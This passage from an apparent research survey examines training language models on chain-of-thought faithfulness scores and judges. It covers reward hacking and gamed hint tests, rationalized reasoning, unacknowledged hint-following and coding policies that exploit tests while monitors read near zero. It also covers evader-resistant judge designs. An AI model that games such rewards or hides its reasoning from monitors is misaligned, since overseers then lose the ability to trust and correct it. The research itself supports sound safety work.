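| The hint test itself | 26.1% | 71.2% (42 of 59) | 0.503 | 0.587 |

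The policy trained on the hint test got by far the best score on that test and the worst on everything else. It was less accurate, and both intervention measures fell on all four data sets. Koretz and colleagues found the same pattern in a school district, where pupils scored high on the test they had practised but not on another.

The reward explains how this could happen. A trace passed the hint test if it contained any of ten phrases, including "You think", "I agree" and the word "Hint", so merely mentioning the hint was enough. The test also ignored false admissions. The changed answers that it did count rose by 14% over the four data sets, so the policy was probably also following hints more often. Both the admission and the change of answer could earn reward, so the improvement is hard to call faithfulness.

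Listener agreement did better on the held-out measures, raising seven of the eight intervention scores. A loss of accuracy does not explain this well, because REMUL raised most of those scores and accuracy together. But the effect on hint admissions is small. On the puzzles in the table, there were 34 admissions before listener training and 34 after it, out of slightly fewer changed answers, and 35 after REMUL. On a larger set of logic puzzles, with about 1,250 changed answers, the admission rate rose from 67.3% to 70.1% under REMUL, which is only about one and a half standard errors if the two samples are independent. The main evidence for a real gain is that similar small rises appeared across four data sets and two models.

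The training was also brief. It used 1,250 questions, each three times, with five responses per question, or about 60 batches. With much more training, a policy might learn to steer its listeners' answers without explaining anything, for instance by stating its own answer in the first lines of the reasoning, where every listener would see it.

### Rewarding the answer's dependence on the text

Intervention measures are harder to game by adding a phrase, because they test whether changing the reasoning changes the answer, but they also have weaknesses.

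Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, trained Gemma-3-4B on logic puzzles and number games with GRPO. Every run rewarded correct answers, and all but one added a bonus, each based on a different faithfulness measure. They then gave the trained models a hint test on 27 data sets, and a separate model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A higher sycophancy score in the last column means the model was more inclined to go along with hints.

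| Measure rewarded alongside correct answers | Hint acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| None | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Change in answer when the reasoning is cut short | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| Change in the answer's probability when steps are removed | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Change in answer when a mistake is inserted | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Whether the reasoning is enough for another model | 13.3% | 0.106 |
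| Drop in the answer's probability when steps are reordered | 34.0% | 0.218 |

Four of the five faithfulness rewards made the policy less likely to acknowledge a hint than it was before any training. The worst was early answering, which researchers have used for years to measure faithfulness.

The policies had learned to produce answers that changed easily. Those whose rewards were based on removing text from their traces wrote about 350 and 316 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 after training on correct answers alone. Fewer than a third of their traces derived the final answer. Yu and colleagues think these policies partly guessed the answer, so almost any cut could change it. Short traces also have less room to mention a hint.

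When the reward was based on inserted mistakes, the policy checked its work less. The share of traces with signs of self-correction fell from 18% to 12%, and the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. A model that does not catch errors is easily misled by inserted ones, which the measure counts as faithfulness. Sometimes the policy set up the right expression and then wrote down a wrong result that matched the hint.

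Yu and colleagues designed the measure in the last row to avoid these tricks. It keeps every step but shuffles the order. If ℓ(*s*) is the average log-probability per token of the answer after reasoning *s*, the score is ℓ for the original order minus the mean ℓ for two shuffled versions. GRPO then ranks the correct responses in each group by this score. Shortening the reasoning does not help in the same way, and the policy still wrote 1,762 tokens on average. It was also more accurate on new kinds of puzzle than the policy trained only on correct answers, at 46.8% compared with 41.8%.

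Acknowledgements increased, but the sycophancy score also doubled. If that score is the share of answers that switched to the hint, then unacknowledged switches rose from about 8% of answers in the untrained model to 14% after training, roughly the same as for early answering. These figures are approximate because they multiply averages over four types of hint, but they suggest that someone monitoring the policy could face more hidden influence after training, even though a larger share of the influence is visible. This hint test could not detect false admissions either.

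A frozen copy of the original model computes the shuffling score, so the score depends only on what the policy writes. This makes it in effect a text-only judge, like the probe of Parekh and Goyal. It measures whether the original model would have needed the steps in that order, not whether the trained policy still relies on its own reasoning. A policy could in principle learn to write reasoning with a strict order after settling on the answer some other way.

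Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, used an intervention score more gently, to select training examples. They replaced one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how far the log-probability of its original answer fell. They then fine-tuned three models for one epoch on traces where the replacement had clearly disrupted the reasoning, with a KL penalty to keep each model close to its starting point.

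Mistral-7B trained on faithfulness scores reached 1.71 on school mathematics, compared with 1.16 for a version trained only for accuracy. Replacing a reasoning step typically made the original answer about 5.5 times less likely, up from 3.2 times. Scores also rose on two measures not used directly in training, one that replaces a step without letting the model write a new continuation and one that cuts the reasoning short. Accuracy fell from 50% to 41% on school mathematics but rose on another task. The trade-off was much steeper without training on correct answers. In that case, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on school mathematics rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%.

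Swaroop and colleagues take the agreement between three measures as evidence of a real change in reasoning, but all three test whether disturbing the reasoning text changes the answer. The training examples show a model continuing from an irrelevant statement instead of rejecting it, which could raise all three scores by making the model easier to derail. One of the disturbances, cutting the reasoning short, is also the basis of the reward that reduced hint acknowledgement the most in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

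A model can also come to depend on its reasoning because nothing else is available. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined two techniques, neither of which used a faithfulness score as a reward. They trained models to follow the given reasoning even if it led to a different answer, or if the question was misleading or missing. They then blocked the model's attention to the question while it wrote its answer, so that it had to work from the reasoning.

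An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions separated the effects of training and blocking. One measure replaces the reasoning with filler and checks whether the answer changes. Its score rose from 0.042 to 0.078 with training alone, to 0.610 with blocking alone, and to 0.636 with both. Training helped more on measures that closely resembled its own examples. So most of the gain on the less familiar tests came from blocking, a constraint that the policy could not learn to evade. Blocking still does not force the written reasoning to be complete, because the model's internal states at each word can carry information about the question. A hint could influence the answer through those states without appearing in the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests methods that instead alter the training update.

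### When a judge's verdict is the reward

Several recent systems base the reward on the verdict of a model that reads the reasoning. Most of them use "faithful" to mean true to a set of documents, which is easier to check than whether the reasoning reflects the policy's computation.

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, the reward includes the average of the judge's four yes-or-no checks. The main faithfulness result is based on the same judge's overall verdict on each trace. A higher score alone therefore cannot distinguish better reasoning from a policy that has adapted to the judge.

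*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) trains small models to answer questions from a supplied text. It scores each reasoning step with a learned reward model and also restarts the reasoning from shortened versions to see how it continues. The method reduced unsupported claims, while GRPO that rewarded only correct answers increased them, even in reasoning that reached the correct answer. A language model did part of the evaluation here too, so some of the measured gain could reflect preferences it shares with the reward model.

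*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) separates the two roles more carefully. Its reward judge compares the reasoning with the text that the policy received, and a second judge compares it with a passage of evidence kept out of training. A policy that had only learned to score well with the first judge would find it harder to score well with the second. But both judges are language models with rubrics, so they would probably both overrate fluent writing.

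*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compared two training methods, but neither optimized faithfulness. The GRPO rewards covered format and correct numbers, and the DPO pairs came from a general set of preferences about mathematics solutions. At 14 billion parameters, a judge that rated coherence and correctness gave the GRPO model 0.748 and the DPO model 0.576. A second measure tested whether the reasoning implied a reference solution. Mohammadi and colleagues did not report scores for the untrained models, so we cannot tell whether either method improved on them. The results show that GRPO produced better-written mathematics than DPO in this set-up, at least in the larger models, but not that GRPO is a good way to train for faithfulness.

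A judge can also fail as a reward because it is too lenient. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that if a prompted judge gives every trace in a GRPO group the same score, the score cannot affect their ranking, and training rewards only success on the task. The paper's own reward model was trained on sound and deliberately damaged traces for the same problem, the kind of comparison GRPO needs.

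Nearly equal scores may be worse than identical ones. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, and the judge gives three of them 0.95 and the fourth 0.96. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the fourth gets a value of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, as if the difference were large. The policy then learns from that 0.01 difference, even if it is only noise or reflects the judge's preference for confident wording. *Structured Prompt Optimization* guards against this by discarding groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so the judge's score never determines the ranking by itself.

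## How can one tell whether a score that was trained on still measures faithfulness?

A held-out measure can help show whether training on a faithfulness score made a policy more faithful or only taught it how to earn a high score. In an experiment called FaithMATE, Sun and colleagues trained models on several faithfulness measures, one at a time, and recorded whether the other measures also rose. All of these are intervention or attribution measures, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned judges.

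### Six ways to score the same reasoning

Four of the measures change the written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a model that calculates 5! by writing that it equals 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that this product is 120, and that the answer is therefore 120. The times in the table are averages per trace on an A100, a common AI chip.

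| Measure | Procedure | Sign of faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off after the first line and ask for the answer | The answer changes | 0.04 s |
| Adding mistakes | Change 120 to 100 and let the model continue | The answer changes | 3.9 s |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | The answer changes | 0.04 s |
| Paraphrasing | Write "1 times 2 times 3" and so on, and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | 5.4 s |
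| CC-SHAP | Work out which words of the question influence the answer and which influence the reasoning | The same words influence both | 5 min |
| Unlearning | Remove the content of one step from the model's weights and ask again | The answer changes | 20 min |

Sun and colleagues used graded versions of the first four. The score is *p* − *p*′, where *p* is the probability of the model's original answer after the original reasoning and *p*′ is the probability of that same answer after the altered reasoning. Larger scores are better, except for paraphrasing, where the best score is zero.

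The unlearning measure comes from Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They train the model for five rounds to make the content words of one step less likely, with a penalty for changing its other predictions. The edited model then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the original model probably relied on the content of that step. To check that the editing had not damaged the models more generally, Tutek and colleagues also asked them 20 other questions. On average, at least 94.8% of those answers stayed the same.

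An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have another way to reach the answer. The measure therefore gives a lower limit on how often reasoning is faithful. It also misses influences that the reasoning doesn't mention, since it removes only what the model wrote. It correlated at only 0.15 with people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer. This suggests that it does not simply measure plausibility, although a noisy measure would also correlate weakly.

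Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how a classifier identifies an admission.

For each question, they sampled 40 traces and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either with DPO, on the highest- and lowest-scoring traces, or to imitate only the highest-scoring trace. They did this for every measure except CC-SHAP, which they used only for evaluation. This produced 60 trained models across three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two data sets, OpenBookQA (science questions) and LogiQA (logic puzzles).

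### Did the other measures rise too?

DPO raised the measure it trained on in 29 of 30 cases, and imitation did so in 26 of 30. The gains often carried over to other measures. Training on one of the four text-based measures raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on unlearning raised the other five measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues excluded one Llama model from the LogiQA count because it did exceptionally badly on the text-based measures. Only one of its five scores rose, and only slightly, so including it would make the count 24 of 30.

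Gains on one text-based measure carried over to the others less reliably, in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If training were equally likely to raise or lower the other measures, the expected count would be 36. The cases are not independent, because each trained model contributes three. A tiny rise also counts as much as a large one.

The scores of individual models are more informative. The next table shows the scores of Llama-3.1-8B after DPO on OpenBookQA. It serves the same purpose as Campbell and Fiske's matrix of traits and methods, but contains scores instead of correlations. Bold marks the measure used in training.

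| Trained on | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (best at 0) | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 | 0.225 |
| Early answering | **0.148** | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 | 0.288 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.119 | **0.191** | 0.163 | −0.038 | 0.235 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | **0.179** | −0.011 | 0.240 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | **−0.012** | 0.259 |
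| Unlearning | 0.139 | 0.096 | 0.181 | −0.054 | **0.298** |

Training on filler tokens improved every other measure, as expected if the reasoning had become more faithful. Each improvement was larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

Training on added mistakes, by contrast, nearly doubled the added-mistakes score, from 0.097 to 0.191, but left the early-answering score flat and made the paraphrasing score worse. The scores for filler tokens and unlearning rose slightly, but within the margin of error. A researcher who had only the added-mistakes score would report a large gain in faithfulness that the other scores barely support.

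The training method also matters. When Llama was trained to imitate the traces that scored highest on added mistakes, its early answering score did rise, by 0.050, but its paraphrasing score got worse by 0.058.

Lanham and colleagues found that early answering and adding mistakes largely agreed on which tasks had faithful reasoning when no model had been trained on either measure. Two measures can therefore agree before training and diverge, as they did here, once a policy is trained on one of them.

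Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more reliable training target because its gains carried over most consistently. The Llama results are a reason for some caution, since training on unlearning gave the worst paraphrasing score in the table. Across all three models, this training improved the paraphrasing score in only two of six cases on OpenBookQA.

### Rising together for the wrong reason

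Agreement between measures is good evidence only if nothing except faithfulness would make them all rise. But all four text-based measures include *p*, the probability of the answer after the original reasoning.

Suppose *p* is 0.80, cutting the reasoning short lowers it to 0.68, and replacing the reasoning with dots lowers it to 0.65. The early-answering score is then 0.12 and the filler-token score is 0.15. If training teaches the policy to end its reasoning by restating its choice more firmly, *p* might rise to 0.90 while the other two probabilities stay the same. Both scores would rise by 0.10, even though the earlier steps matter no more than before. The unlearning measure is not calculated from *p*, so agreement with it is more convincing.

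A score can also rise because the policy's answers have become easier to change. The early-answering, added-mistake and filler-token tests all give a higher score to a policy whose answer changes when its reasoning is disturbed. The answer may change because the policy uses its reasoning, or because the policy has become easy to disrupt, like the policies in Yu and colleagues' work that stopped correcting errors. Paraphrasing the reasoning helps distinguish the two, because a policy that uses its reasoning should keep its answer when only the wording changes.

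Another experiment by Sun and colleagues points towards derailing. They merged pairs of trained Llama models by adding the changes that training had made to the weights. Merging the early-answering and filler-token models raised those two scores to 0.376 and 0.380, more than twice what either model had reached alone. But the paraphrasing score worsened to −0.040, although each model alone had improved it. All six merged pairs did worse on paraphrasing than the untrained model, including the three that contained a model trained on paraphrasing.

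Scores can also rise because the reasoning text fits the answer better. When asked which wheel would stop a car quicker, Qwen2.5-7B chose the one with wet brake pads. Before training, its reasoning favoured dry pads, contradicting its answer. After training, it wrote that wet pads increase friction because water "acts as a bonding agent", and its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The score would be the same whether this is a more accurate record of why the model chose wet pads or an invented justification that matches the choice.

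A model's ability can also affect its faithfulness score. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined a simpler measure that Lanham and colleagues had used because it predicted their other results. The measure is how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which is treated as a sign of unfaithfulness. Once Bentham and colleagues had corrected for models' preferences for particular answer letters, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the measure. Capable models can often answer correctly without writing any reasoning, so they score as unfaithful. In FaithMATE, accuracy rose in every OpenBookQA case, by six to eight points on average, so ability changed along with the faithfulness scores.

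### Averages and individual traces

Two measures can both rise on average even if they rise on different traces. Sun and colleagues listed the 20 Qwen traces that gained most on each measure. The lists for the four text-based measures overlapped heavily, and more than half of the 27 questions on them appeared on at least two lists. The unlearning list shared only one to three traces with each text-based list, so the gains on unlearning and on the text-based measures came mostly from different traces.

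Before training, however, the measures were somewhat related. For 15% to 25% of questions, the trace with the highest unlearning score among the 40 samples also had the highest score on a given text-based measure. If the rankings were unrelated, this would happen for only 2.5% of questions.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found similarly weak agreement between measures in an untrained model. In a small comparison on LogiQA, the paper's own intervention measure correlated at about 0.10 with text-based measures and 0.25 with unlearning. The paper concludes that its measure captures something the others miss. That is possible, but correlations would also be this low if one of the measures had little to do with faithfulness.

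Training rewards individual traces, so a judge may reward the wrong traces from a policy even if it agrees with a held-out measure about which policy is more faithful.

Sun and colleagues state that they do not verify that any measure is valid. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the FaithMATE paper, Sun (2026) adds that the framework cannot determine which measure comes closest to genuine faithfulness. The training was also mild, since the researchers scored all traces beforehand, and most gains were a few hundredths of a point.

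### A test for a judge after training

FaithMATE tests whether a gain on one measure also appears on others. A developer who has trained a policy against a judge needs to know this and also whether the judge still scores equally faithful traces alike, a condition called measurement invariance. The test below covers both. The developer has to plan it before training because it requires checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved before training and at several points during it.

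At each checkpoint, the developer draws a random sample of traces and labels each one as faithful or unfaithful. Human readers, like the experts who worked for Shen and colleagues, are a risky source of labels because training against a judge can remove the visible signs of unfaithfulness they rely on. They would then label the improved rationalizations as faithful.

The developer can avoid this with reruns, asking each question several times with a hint and several times without, using kinds of hint that were not used in training. A trace is unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the reasoning omits this. It is also unfaithful if it attributes the answer to a hint that made no difference, so a policy can't pass by citing every hint. The judge should not receive the rerun results unless it also gets them in normal use.

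Edited models, like the pairs that Zaman and Srivastava used, can supply further labels, but only for judges with evidence beyond the text.

The labelling method must stay the same at every checkpoint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* gives three published rates at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints: 39% from an earlier study, and 74.8% and 94.8% from the paper's own two methods. Changing the classifier mid-run could easily hide an effect of training or make one appear where there is none. Ready-made labels also need checking. When Angdembay and colleagues used FaithCoT-Bench, its documentation had the meanings of the label codes reversed.

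### Comparing the judge's errors over time

With these labels, the developer can calculate what share of faithful traces and what share of unfaithful traces the judge passes at each checkpoint. If either share changes between checkpoints, the score no longer means the same thing. The developer should also calculate both shares separately for each type of hint, and for right and wrong answers.

The samples need to be fairly large. With 200 unfaithful traces at each of two checkpoints, a rise in their pass rate from 20% to 30% is about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 traces at each, the same rise is only about 1.2 standard errors. Successful training makes large samples harder to collect, because unfaithful traces become rare. If only 5% of traces are unfaithful, a developer has to test about 4,000 to find 200. Several traces from one question also provide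 less information than the same number from different questions. Angdembay and colleagues had almost four traces per question, so they resampled whole questions when they calculated uncertainty.

With new pass rates for faithful and unfaithful traces, the developer can correct the estimated share of faithful traces, but the correction becomes less precise as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by the gap between the two rates. If that gap shrinks from 70 points to 20, a 3-point error in the overall pass rate shifts the estimate by 15 points instead of about 4.

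### Adding a held-out measure

The labels cover only influences that the developer planted, so the test also needs a held-out measure that works differently from both the judge and the labels. Unlearning is a good choice because it changes the model's weights and doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads. Paraphrasing the reasoning takes little extra compute and can reveal a policy that has become easily disrupted by changes in wording.

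The developer should also record the policy's accuracy, confidence and reasoning length, in case one of them explains the gain. For example, one of the measures in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* becomes unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Training that makes a policy more confident could change such a measure without changing the policy's faithfulness.

The held-out measure must not influence which checkpoint the developer keeps. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the developer chooses the one with the highest held-out score, chance alone will make that score about 1.9 standard errors too high.

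The table gives the likeliest explanation of each result, assuming that the judge's average score rose during training.

| Held-out measure | Judge's error rates | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | The policy is more faithful and the judge still works |
| Rises | Worse | The policy is more faithful, but the judge is a poorer monitor than before |
| Flat or falling | Worse | The policy has learned to exploit the judge |
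| Flat or falling | Steady | The policy has improved on the planted hints only, or the held-out measure is insensitive |

The last row does not show that the policy has become more faithful in general. If the judge's error rates are steady and its average score has risen, a larger share of the labelled traces must be faithful. But the policy may have learned only to report hints, as Hase and Potts found when they tested their policies on other kinds of question.

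### Checking behaviour, and repeating the run

The developer also needs a check that ignores the reasoning and records what the policy does. For a coding policy, this could be a set of hidden tests not used in the reward. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained coding policies with a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, based on a score for how early the policy settled on its answer. All six runs ended with a median score of zero, but the share of programs that exploited the tests ranged from 9% to 94%. The share varied almost as widely between runs that differed only in their random seed.

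In a hint test, the corresponding figure is the share of all responses in which the hint changed the answer but the reasoning concealed it. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that the admission rate alone is not enough.

Because runs can differ so much, a result from one run may not hold for the next. Sun and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling test questions, which leaves out variation between runs. Three runs per method are too few for a firm comparison. Even if all three runs with one judge fail and all three with another succeed, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.1. With four runs each, the same complete split would give *p* = 0.03.

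The judge's verdicts can vary too. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of the instability in the verdicts of several faithfulness detectors to random seeds, and the rest to changes in the kind of trace. Averaging over four seeds removed much of the instability. A developer should therefore average the same number of verdicts per trace at every checkpoint, or random variation could look like a loss of validity.

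The full test requires scoring 12,000 traces, from 500 questions at six checkpoints in each of four runs. On one A100, early answering would take about nine minutes and unlearning about 4,000 hours. Using unlearning on only 50 questions, at the first and last checkpoints, would cut this to about 133 hours, but it could then detect only large changes.

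## What can keep the score valid during training?

A developer can try to prevent a judge from failing during training. Researchers have tested most of the remedies on reward models for correctness or general quality, so the evidence for faithfulness judges is largely indirect. Each remedy also works against only some of the errors a policy could exploit.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from the original policy. This keeps the policy's outputs closer to the kind of text used to check the judge, so it should help most against extremal failures.

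However, the KL penalty doesn't make the judge more accurate. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training has succeeded without a KL penalty.

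How much a KL penalty helps depends on how common the exploitable text is before training. Suppose a judge wrongly adds one point to any trace with a certain feature, and training reaches the best policy for a penalty of strength β = 0.5. Each trace with the feature then becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to traces without it. If 0.1% of traces had the feature before training, about 0.7% have it afterwards, but if 20% had it, the share rises to 65%. A KL penalty can therefore keep an unusual trick rare, but it gives little protection against a habit that policies already have before training, such as using a hint without saying so.

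*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization does not mitigate errors with heavy tails, which include rare but very large errors. For example, suppose one trace in a million contains a phrase that a judge overrates by 1,000 points. Raising the phrase's frequency to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence but raises the policy's average score by 10 points. Most faithfulness judges have a maximum score, which prevents this extreme case. If scores spanned only one point, the same change could raise the average by at most 0.01 points.

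Early stopping has a similar limitation, and it also requires a way to tell when to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator model would reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Stopping in time would have avoided the collapse, but the evaluator would still have had the weakness. Rentschler and Roberts could also measure true accuracy to decide when to stop, whereas a developer training for faithfulness would have only an imperfect held-out measure.

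*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studies coding models that were penalized when a detector found signs of deception in their activations. It reports that the models could end up honest if both the KL regularization and the detector penalty were strong enough.

### Adding more judges

If different judges make different mistakes, a trace that exploits one judge should gain less from their average score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this with experiments that used a gold reward model in place of human raters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles reduced overoptimization. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made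 similar errors.

More recent results agree. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their experiment with the average score from four evaluators from different model families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found empty phrases that most evaluators accepted.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why with a standard formula. If *J* judges each have an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

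σ² [ 1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J* ].

As *J* grows, this approaches ρσ², not zero. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and no number of judges can reduce it more than two independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab also show that when a developer picks the best of *K* responses by the mean score, the expected overstatement from these errors is at most √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* is the error variance if the errors are normal. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would lower this bound by only 29% compared with one judge.

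Disagreement between the judges does not reveal shared errors either. Suppose all of them give two extra points for a confident tone. Their scores would be the same if confident reasoning really were two points more faithful, so the scores alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Using the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help, because the lowest score includes the same two points.

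Text-only faithfulness judges are likely to share some errors, even if different companies built them, because they all lack the same evidence about what produced the answer. A second judge adds more if it has different evidence, such as the result of rerunning the question without a hint.

A developer needs an outside measure to estimate the error that the judges share, but noise in that measure can look like shared error. If the measure rates a trace too low, every judge appears to have rated it too high. Afrin and Shihab solve this with two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. For faithfulness, a developer might use reruns with and without hints as one measure and unlearning as the other, though it is uncertain whether their errors are independent.

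### Retraining the judge

The judge can also learn from the text the policy writes during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this evaluator–policy co-evolution and describes it as an important defence against an outdated judge.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeatedly retraining a reward model for general response quality. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared new responses from the current policy. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then optimized a policy against it. Overoptimization decreased each round, but the gains mostly shrank after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

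Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round worked much better than the alternatives, which suggests that a judge should not learn only from the newest text. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had overoptimized them.

Keeping a judge's score valid may require changing how it scores responses as well as what it looks for. For example, a new criterion for unsupported statistics might barely lower the score of a response that contains them, while a separate penalty would have a clear effect. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model inspect a policy's outputs after every five training steps and propose changes to the criteria, the scoring method or how the scores were combined. It tested each proposal on the same recent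 outputs and kept the old system if no proposal was better. On writing and roleplay tasks, this reduced reward hacking and helped when the scores had become too similar to guide training.

Retraining isn't always necessary in a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a fixed, calibrated judge of correctness, meaning that answers it scored 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. Over 25,600 answers from a changing policy, the typical gap between its scores and the true accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a simpler judge built on the same model. The average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The experiment had an answer key to confirm this, which a faithfulness judge would lack.

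### Where would fresh labels come from?

Wolf and colleagues could get unlimited correct labels from their gold model. But human readers and language models would label new traces less reliably as the policy's rationalizations improved, and retraining on those labels could lead the judge to score the rationalizations higher.

Some methods need no new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old labels, but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't teach the judge to recognize a new trick that appears in none of the labelled traces. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) instead trains the reward model on comparisons between the policy's outputs before and after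 an update, treating the later outputs as better. Using this method for a faithfulness judge would mean assuming that the update made the policy's reasoning more faithful, when the developer needs to find out whether it did.

Rentschler and Roberts have evidence that a judge can fail even if it keeps changing during training. In the run that collapsed, the policy was its own evaluator, so the evaluator's weights changed with every update, but it received no new information about which answers were right. Accuracy stayed stable when they gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the questions, and fell only slightly when they gave it 1%.

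Such a small share may have been enough partly because of how they calculated the reward. When the evaluator knows the correct answer, it can assign "Yes" an extremely low log-probability for a wrong answer. Unlike standard GRPO, their method did not divide by the standard deviation within each group, so these few questions could have a large effect. A developer who uses standard GRPO might need to check more questions.

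Hint tests could give a faithfulness judge similar help if it received the rerun results for a small share of questions, much as Ferreira and colleagues gave their reward model information about what had changed the answer. In the mathematics case, only the evaluator received the correct answers, so the policy could not tell which answers the evaluator would check. But a hint appears in the policy's own prompt, so the policy could learn to be candid about hints and rationalize elsewhere.

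The developer could reduce this risk by removing ordinary facts from ordinary questions, as Bürger and colleagues did with patient records. The policy then can't predict which fact the developer will remove, so the judge would get labels for influences that the policy can't distinguish from those in ordinary questions. This takes many more samples, because a single fact often changes the probability of an answer by only a few percentage points.

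### Rewarding informative reasoning

Another approach is to reward reasoning that is informative about the policy's output, as Bakker and Anwar did. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, estimate this for each response by comparing the policy's own reasoning with the other traces it wrote for the same question. For an output *o*, reasoning *z* and question *x*, the estimate is

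*Î* = log π(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log [ (1/*K*) Σₖ π(*o* | *z*ₖ, *x*) ],

where the sum covers all *K* = 16 traces in the group. If the policy gives answer D a probability of 0.90 after its actual reasoning, but only 0.45 on average across the group, the estimate is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The reward adjusts this for the output's length and has an upper limit.

Their theory explains why this might help a monitor. Let *Y* be the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether the output exploits a flaw in the tests. Reading the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information the reasoning carries about *Y* beyond what the question reveals. If *I* is 0.02 nats, for example, accuracy can improve by at most 20 percentage points. If *Y* depends only on the question and the output, *I* can't exceed the information the reasoning carries about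 the whole output, likewise beyond what the question reveals. Making the reasoning more informative about the output therefore allows better monitoring but doesn't guarantee it.

Anwar and colleagues compared this reward with one based directly on a monitor's accuracy. The accuracy reward is +1 if the monitor's verdict matches a trusted label and −1 if it does not, so a policy that fools the monitor gets −1. With an ordinary monitor reward, the policy gains whenever the monitor reports no cheating, even if the monitor is wrong.

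All three training tasks could be hacked. The coding task used only two tests, both visible, the mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct, and the task of translating theorems into the formal language Lean accepted any statement that compiled. Each cell in the table gives the share of outputs that were hacks, followed by the monitor's accuracy.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
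|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96% / 92% | 99% / 32% | 85% / 16% |
| Task and favourable verdicts | 72% / 28% | 97% / 6% | 98% / 1% |
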